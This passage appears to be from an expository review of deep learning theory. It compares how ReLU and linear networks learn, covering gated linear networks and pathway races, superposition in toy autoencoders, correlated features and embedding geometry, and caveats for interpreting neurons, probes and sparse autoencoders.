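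Deeper networks are harder to analyse. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network and a linear network, each with three weight matrices, on a linear target, using symmetric inputs and the same small starting weights. The first and last matrices had nearly the same rank-one structure in both networks. In the middle matrix, the weights that were negative in the linear network were close to zero in the ReLU network, so the ReLU network's matrix had two separate blocks and a rank of two. They conjectured that this pattern forms in general, and proved that a network that already has it keeps it and follows the deep linear equations with different constants.

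### Biases and asymmetric data

The symmetry argument fails if the network has biases. Biases act like weights on an extra input that is always 1, so each input x becomes (x, 1), and its opposite, (−x, −1), never occurs in the data. A wide enough ReLU network with biases can also approximate any continuous function, including odd ones.

In practice, no dataset is perfectly symmetric either. To test a small asymmetry, Zhang and colleagues moved one of six data points a distance δ out of place. The ReLU network first learned a nearly linear function and stayed on a plateau for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ, then learned a nonlinear solution. Even after it learned the nonlinear solution, its decision boundaries ran close to the data points, so small changes to the inputs could easily change the network's predictions.

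*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* found that, in its experiments in the rich regime, adding biases made ReLU networks behave more like linear networks early in training, including on image classification. On nonlinear problems, the resemblance was temporary. Biases can therefore strengthen a linear stage at the beginning of training and still remove a limit on what the network eventually learns.

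Biases that start at zero also have no effect if training barely changes them. Zhang and colleagues cite Holzmüller and Steinwart, who studied leaky ReLU networks with biases and a single input. For certain data, the biases stayed close to zero, and the networks did no better than linear regression.

### Linear networks with gates

XOR needs the switching that symmetric data make irrelevant. We can write a ReLU as

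ReLU(z) = gz

where the gate g is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, built a solvable model by treating the gates as given. Their gated deep linear network is a linear network in which each unit, layer or connection can be on for some inputs and off for others. The training data specify the gates for every example along with its input and target, and training changes only the weights.

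A pathway is a chain of connections from an input to an output. It is on for an example only if every gate along it is on. If g_p is 1 when pathway p is on and 0 otherwise, the pathway learns from its own input-output correlation:

Σyx(p) = average of g_p yxᵀ

The pathways also interact through input correlations, which average xxᵀ over the examples where two pathways are both on. No other statistics of the data affect training. With N pathways between the same input and output, there can be N input-output matrices and N² input matrices instead of one of each.

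For XOR, Saxe and colleagues used four pathways, each active for one example. The pathway for (1, −1) has the correlation (1, −1)/4, which is a single mode of strength √2/4, or about 0.35. The other three pathways have modes of the same strength. Without gates, the four correlations would add to zero, as in the table at the start of this section. With gates, each pathway is an ordinary two-layer linear network that learns its one example along an S-shaped curve.

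They compared this solution with ten runs of a ReLU network that had 128 hidden units and started from very small weights. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the hidden units fell into four groups, one for each example. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the loss of a ReLU network on an XOR-like task matched that of four linear networks trained on one example each.

The task alone doesn't determine this arrangement. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) trained ReLU networks with only two hidden units on XOR and found six qualitatively different solutions among the 296 that converged. The four-pathway account accurately describes wide networks whose weights start near zero, but other networks may solve XOR with different gates.

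### The race between pathways

When several pathways could fit the same data, the ones that learn fastest reduce the error first and leave less for the others to learn. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race. A pathway has an advantage if its input-output correlation has a large singular value, and a weight matrix learns faster if more active pathways pass through it.

In the earlier task with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, suppose one pathway is on for all four items and another only for the canary. The strongest mode has strength 2.65 in the shared pathway and 1.73 in the canary pathway. If both modes started at 0.001 and the pathways were trained separately, the modes would be half learned at times 1.49 and 2.15, respectively. When the pathways train together, the shared pathway learns what the items have in common before the canary pathway has grown much.

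Saxe and colleagues used a routing task to study how sharing weights between routes affects generalisation. The network had seven groups of inputs and seven of outputs, and had to send information from a chosen input group to a chosen output group. Each group had its own input or output weights, and all the routes shared a matrix in the middle. Training covered only four output groups for each input group, or 28 of the 49 possible routes.

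An input matrix takes part in four of the trained routes, while the middle matrix takes part in all 28. Let b₁ be the strength of a mode in the input and output matrices, and b₂ its strength in the middle matrix. With M groups, training conserves

Mb₁² − b₂²

If all the weights start small, b₂ ends up about √M times as large as b₁, or about 2.65 times with seven groups (M = 7). In the simulations, the first hidden layer represented each item the same way whichever group of inputs it came from. The network also gave the correct outputs on all 21 routes it had not been trained on.

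This striking result depends heavily on the gates. They switched off the irrelevant inputs and outputs from the beginning, so the network only had to learn one linear map that was the same for every route. The experiment shows that sharing leads to generalisation when the gates suit the task, but not that an ordinary network would find suitable gates.

### Using gates to describe ReLU networks

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) call a gated linear network a Rectified Linear Network if it produces the same outputs as a particular ReLU network throughout training. Every ReLU network has one, because the gates can copy the on/off state of every ReLU unit. But this copy is as complicated as the original, so they looked for versions with only a few pathways.

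Their first task was XOR with a third input, which equals Δ for positive examples and −Δ for negative ones. For any Δ above zero, a linear classifier can solve the task using the third input alone. One candidate gated network has two pathways, one for the positive examples and one for the negative ones, and uses only the third input. The other has a pathway for each example, as in ordinary XOR. The strengths of their modes are

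two pathways: Δ/2

four pathways: √(2 + Δ²)/4

| Δ | Two pathways | Four pathways |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The two are equally strong when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below this value, the XOR pathways learn faster even though the task is linearly separable. The loss curves of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units matched those of the faster gated network for each value of Δ, and the ReLU networks changed from a linear to a nonlinear decision boundary near the predicted point. The bias towards learning linear functions first, described earlier, therefore depends on the linear pattern being strong enough.

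Their main task resembles the one Rumelhart's network learned. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and produces the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context, and the rest apply in only one. A linear network can't make the effect of a context depend on the item.

The obvious solution is to have separate units for each context, but the ReLU network didn't learn this. Jarvis and colleagues matched it with a common pathway that is always on and three more pathways that are each on in two of the three contexts. Consider a property that an item has only in context 1. The pathways can produce it like this:

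| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On in contexts 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | off |
| On in contexts 1 and 3 | 1/3 | off | 1/3 |
| On in contexts 2 and 3 | off | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is specific to context 1, although no individual pathway is. Neuroscientists call this kind of coding mixed selectivity. It can mislead anyone trying to interpret a network by switching units off. Removing the last pathway would make the property appear at two-thirds strength in contexts 2 and 3, but its units don't simply represent the property's absence, because they also affect the other outputs.

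The gated network's loss curve closely matched the ReLU network's. The two networks also agreed in the outputs that Jarvis and colleagues sampled during training and in the relative positions of their hidden representations. A gated network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that no other set of gates would produce the same loss curve on this task, apart from trivial changes such as reordering units. Part of their argument is general. Removing an input or output from a pathway can't increase its largest singular value, so pathways that use all the features have an advantage. But they used simulations to compare the last two candidates, pathways that are on in one context and pathways that are on in two. The preference for mixed units is therefore well supported for this dataset but not proven for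 ReLU networks in general.

The same pattern appeared with four and five contexts. With C contexts, the matching network had a common pathway and C others, each on in all but one context. When a second hidden layer was added, every unit in the first hidden layer was on for every example, so that layer acted as a linear one. The second layer used much the same gates as before, although the extra layer could have allowed more complicated ones.

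The match was less exact with two hidden layers. The timing of the drops in loss varied across 100 runs, because the pathways didn't always align with the same modes early in training. The most typical runs of the ReLU and gated networks still agreed closely, and their outputs on the plateaus did too.

### Where the gates come from

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to supply the gates. A ReLU network learns its gates and linear maps together, using the same weights for both. If researchers have to train the ReLU network to find out which units are on, the gated model describes the result of training but doesn't predict it. *The Sign Code* (2026) strengthens this objection by arguing that the on/off patterns are sufficient to carry a network's information and have the dominant causal role when researchers intervene on them. If so, a theory that takes the patterns as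 given leaves out much of what needs explaining.

Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their equations don't select the gates, and offer the race as a guide to which ones are likely to emerge. Jarvis and colleagues reply that their main results don't depend on how anyone finds the gates. They also give a simple clustering method that recovered the correct pathways from a ReLU network trained on the context task. Clustering makes the approach easier to use, but still requires a trained network. They concede the approach is only informative when a few pathways are enough.

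*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a reason why a wide ReLU network might behave like one with only a few units. If one ReLU unit's weights are a positive multiple of another's, gradient flow keeps them that way, so both units are active on the same inputs for the rest of training. A wide network whose units form two such groups therefore acts like a network with two units. The paper argues that ReLU networks learn functions with more kinks in stages, much as linear networks learn maps of increasing rank. Its exact results for ReLU networks concern the saddles and the paths that can connect them. Its detailed analysis of how training follows those paths covers networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their input weights, which excludes ReLU units.

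Another approach is to apply linear theory only once the gates have stopped changing, a condition that *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) states explicitly. While every unit's on/off state is fixed for every training example, the network's output is a product of matrices with fixed gates between them, plus constants. The paper uses this to argue that the readout can finish learning well before the hidden layers reach a simpler structure. In ReLU networks trained on modular addition, the stable rank of the weights fell late in training, which fits that account. The condition does not determine which gates the network will have once they stop changing.

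*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) derived the gates from the starting weights in the special case of two-layer ReLU networks with one output, trained on perpendicular inputs of length 1. Because the inputs are perpendicular, learning one example doesn't change a unit's weighted sum for any other. If a unit is off for an example at the start, that example contributes nothing to the unit's gradient, and no other example can switch the unit on for it. A gate can therefore close during training but never open.

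While a unit is small, it turns towards the examples that it is on for, that have a target of the same sign as its readout weight, and that the network hasn't yet fitted. Let D be the sum of those inputs, each multiplied by its target, divided by the number of training examples n. A unit that starts with size α grows at a rate of ‖D‖, so it becomes large at about

t = ln(1/α)/‖D‖

It then fits all of those examples at once, and the calculation starts again for the remaining units.

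Suppose there are four examples, all with target 1, and two units with positive readout weights. Unit A starts on for examples 1, 2 and 3, and unit B for examples 3 and 4. We can measure time in multiples of ln(1/α):

1. Unit A grows at a rate of √3/4 = 0.43 and unit B at √2/4 = 0.35.
2. Unit A becomes large at time 2.31 and fits examples 1, 2 and 3.
3. Only example 4 remains, so unit B slows to a rate of 1/4. It becomes large at time 3.04 and fits example 4.

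A linear network would learn all four examples together at time 2, since it has one output and therefore only one mode. The ReLU network learns in two stages because of which units happen to be active at the start.

Town and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights approach zero, training follows this sequence of jumps with high probability. They tested this result on a network with six hidden units and 64 examples, and the loss dropped at the times they had calculated without training the network. They also proved that the sum of squares of the final weights is within a constant factor of the minimum needed to fit the data.

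Zhang and colleagues described training on perpendicular inputs more simply, as two linear networks, one for the positive targets and one for the negative. This requires some units to be active at the start of training for every example of one sign. With 32 positive examples, only about one random unit in four billion would meet this condition, which probably explains why a network with six units learned in more stages.

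The derivation depends heavily on the inputs being perpendicular. Even the four XOR inputs violate this condition, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions. When inputs are not perpendicular, learning one example can switch a unit on or off for another, so the starting gates no longer determine which gates can be open later.

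## Storing more features than neurons

Storing information seems easier for a linear network than computing XOR, since the network only has to reproduce its input after passing it through a small hidden layer.

Many neurons (hidden units) in language models respond to several unrelated things, which complicates interpreting the models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examined a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units by giving them overlapping directions in the hidden layer. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a dog.

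### The toy autoencoder

The input to their toy network is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. A matrix W maps the features to m hidden units, where m is less than n, and its transpose maps them back:

linear version: x̂ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU version: x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector b holds a trainable constant for each output, and each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with each feature weighted by its importance. The two versions differ only at the output, since the hidden layer is a linear function of the input in both.

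One experiment used 20 features and five hidden units, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15, however sparse the features were. This is essentially principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance, and is consistent with Baldi and Hornik's theorem about linear networks with a bottleneck.

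The ReLU network did the same when the features were never zero. As they became sparser, the network began to store extra features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more crowded arrangements. With five features and two hidden units, it stored two features when they were dense, four at 80% sparsity, and all five, arranged in a pentagon, at 90%.

### Two features and one hidden unit

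The smallest example has two equally important features and one hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Each feature then has variance v = p/3 − p²/4. With the best constants, the expected loss of the linear network is

v[(1 − w₁²)² + (1 − w₂²)² + 2w₁²w₂²]

The first two terms shrink as the network represents each feature better. The third is interference, the error that each feature causes in the other's output. It depends on the square of w₁w₂, so features in opposite directions interfere as much as features in the same direction.

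The expected loss of the ReLU network is the average of

(x₁ − ReLU(w₁²x₁ + w₁w₂x₂ + b₁))² + (x₂ − ReLU(w₁w₂x₁ + w₂²x₂ + b₂))²

If only the first feature is active and b₂ = 0, the second output is ReLU(w₁w₂x₁). This is zero, as it should be, whenever the two weights have opposite signs.

We can compare storing one feature, with weights (1, 0), to storing both in opposite directions, with weights (1, −1). Storing one feature gives a loss of v in both networks, because the second output's loss is lowest when it always equals its feature's average value.

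With opposite directions and b = 0, the ReLU network makes no error when only one feature is active. Both features are active with probability p², and each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of this error averages 1/6, so the loss summed over the two outputs is 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

| Probability that a feature is active | One feature, either network | Opposite directions, linear | Opposite directions, ReLU |
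|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | 0.00003 |

For the ReLU network, storing both features gives a lower loss than storing one when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57), although adjusting the weights and constants would move this threshold. At p = 0.01, storing both reduces the loss about a hundredfold. For the linear network, these opposite weights give twice the loss of storing one feature at every level of sparsity.

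Shrinking the opposite weights to 0.71 and −0.71 lowers the linear loss to v, the same as storing one feature. The hidden unit then carries the difference between the features, which explains half the variance of each. So a linear network can have overlapping feature directions, but here they don't let it store more.

The constants in b also matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the ReLU network without these constants. When the features were dense and both important, the best weights could be close to (0.71, 0.71), even though the features were uncorrelated. The linear network without constants has the same solution, because both features have a positive average and one hidden unit can capture this shared part.

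### Why sparsity doesn't help a linear network

For any linear network with product matrix M = W₂W₁ and the best constants, the expected squared error is

tr[(I − M)C(I − M)ᵀ]

where C is the covariance matrix of the features. Since no other structure in the data affects this loss, sparsity can affect the best linear solution only by changing the covariance. In the two-feature example, it changes v, which multiplies the loss of every arrangement equally.

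If n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance v, the linear loss is at least (n − m)v, even if the readout has its own weights instead of reusing W. For five features in two hidden units, the loss is therefore at least 3v. A pentagon of unit-length directions gives a loss of 7.5v when the readout reuses W, and shrinking the directions can lower this to 3v, the same loss as dropping three features. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that the optimal loss in the linear case is of the same order as in the case without superposition.

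This limit depends on a loss that counts errors on every feature. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* describes toy models that exceed it without a nonlinearity. If the loss counts only the error on the active feature, interference with inactive features doesn't increase the loss, so many feature directions can fit around a circle.

A linear readout can be useful even when its squared error is very large. Suppose 100,000 features have random unit-length directions in a layer of 1,000 hidden units, and one feature is active with a value of 1. Reading each feature along its own direction gives 1 for the active feature and values of about 0.03 in magnitude for the others, with the largest around 0.14. A cut-off of 0.5 easily identifies the active feature. But the small errors add up to a total squared error of about 100, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs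 zero.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to keep every error below a fixed limit. If at most k of n features are active at once, about k² log n hidden units are enough, and a linear readout can't work with many fewer. A nonlinear readout needs only about k log(n/k). Ignoring the logarithms, ten times as many active features require about 100 times as many hidden units with a linear readout and about ten times as many with a nonlinear one.

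Garg and colleagues proved that adding a constant and an activation function to each linear readout does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can store, so a single ReLU per output doesn't close this gap. The more efficient method uses optimisation to find the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed hidden activities. The ReLU in the toy network greatly reduces the average error on sparse features, but the proof concerns the worst-case error.

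### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent. Now suppose the two features in the earlier example are always active together, though their values still vary independently. A linear network can use weights (0.71, 0.71) and output the average of the two features for both. Its loss is p/12. At p = 0.1, this loss is 0.008, and the network explains 86% of each feature's variance. The ReLU network with opposite weights has a loss of 0.033, because the features now interfere every time they are active.

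Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of merging in ReLU networks with two hidden units and three correlated pairs of features. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the pairs merged one after another until the solution matched PCA. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which uses symmetry to solve toy models of superposition, still left correlated data for future work.

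*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies correlated features in more detail. It points out that interference can be constructive, because an active feature can be evidence for others that tend to occur with it. If the covariance matrix has rank m or less, a linear network with m hidden units can reconstruct every feature perfectly, however many there are, which the paper calls linear superposition. This avoids the earlier limit because the features are redundant, with at most m independent quantities among them.

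In one experiment, linear and ReLU autoencoders learned to reconstruct 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year, where neighbours tend to occur together. With fewer than six hidden units, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as PCA does. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Weight decay favours the PCA-like solution because its squared weights sum to only about m, the number of hidden units, whereas using ReLUs to filter out interference requires a sum of about one per stored feature.

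Prieto and colleagues then trained ReLU autoencoders on passages from WikiText-103, representing each passage by which of 10,000 common words appeared in it. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, much like the one PCA found in the data. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month features.

Linear superposition doesn't necessarily explain how the network stores so many words. Twelve months would fit in 1,000 hidden units without overlapping. In a network with 800 hidden units, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as represented if a readout explained at least half of its variance. A linear readout was enough for only 522 words, fewer than the number of hidden units, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one, so most of the extra storage depended on the ReLU.

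The two mechanisms can also work together on the same word. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better when related words were present. Those words also raised the output for "Beatles" in passages that didn't contain it, and the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed these false positives.

### Predicting the geometry from word statistics

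Linear analysis is better at predicting how related features are arranged. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Their coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a table of normalised co-occurrences, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The hidden coordinates in the canary network had the same form.

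Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of the table are then waves around the calendar. If the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, the two main coordinates of month k are proportional to

cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12)

which place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues found close agreement between the predicted geometry and both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models.

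Removing all the direct co-occurrences between months from the table left the circle largely intact in word embeddings. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", still carried enough information to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why embeddings of musical chords form the circle of fifths.

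Correlations in the inputs also make the arrangement more repeatable across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions in separately trained networks with six classes and two hidden dimensions. The average correlation of these angles between runs was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.92 for inputs with what the paper calls global correlations. When many arrangements are equally good for a given input covariance, separately trained networks end up with different ones.

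Pairwise statistics can't account for every such pattern, though. Karkada and colleagues note that language models also use context: when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular in later layers, which their theory doesn't explain. Circles also appear in networks trained on modular addition, where Prieto and colleagues deliberately used uncorrelated inputs. Those networks form circles because sines and cosines are useful for computing the answer. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show that it came from the covariance of the data.

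### Interpreting neurons and directions

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is weak evidence of superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions, rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but a linear readout can still recover each feature perfectly. Linear networks can also have neurons that respond to several features. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of this mixing in trained models comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

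A linear probe can also score poorly on a feature that the network stores well, so a low score doesn't show that the feature is absent. In the two-feature example with opposite directions and p = 0.1, the best linear probe explains half the variance of each feature, while the ReLU readout explains 95%.

A perfect linear probe for a feature may point in a different direction from the one in which the network stores that feature. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A perfect probe for "cat" is (1, −1), because its dot product with the "cat" direction is 1 and with the "happy" direction is 0. Adding (1, −1) to the hidden layer would also change how the network represents "happy", so a good direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering.

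Correlated features can have sensibly arranged directions even when the network stores them inaccurately. Prieto and colleagues found that words still formed meaningful clusters when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. Such a word's direction may mostly reflect the words it occurs with.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in language models. They reconstruct hidden activities from a few active directions at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that they mix correlated features when the number of active directions is set too low, even if the true directions are perpendicular. Overlap between the directions they find may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network being studied.
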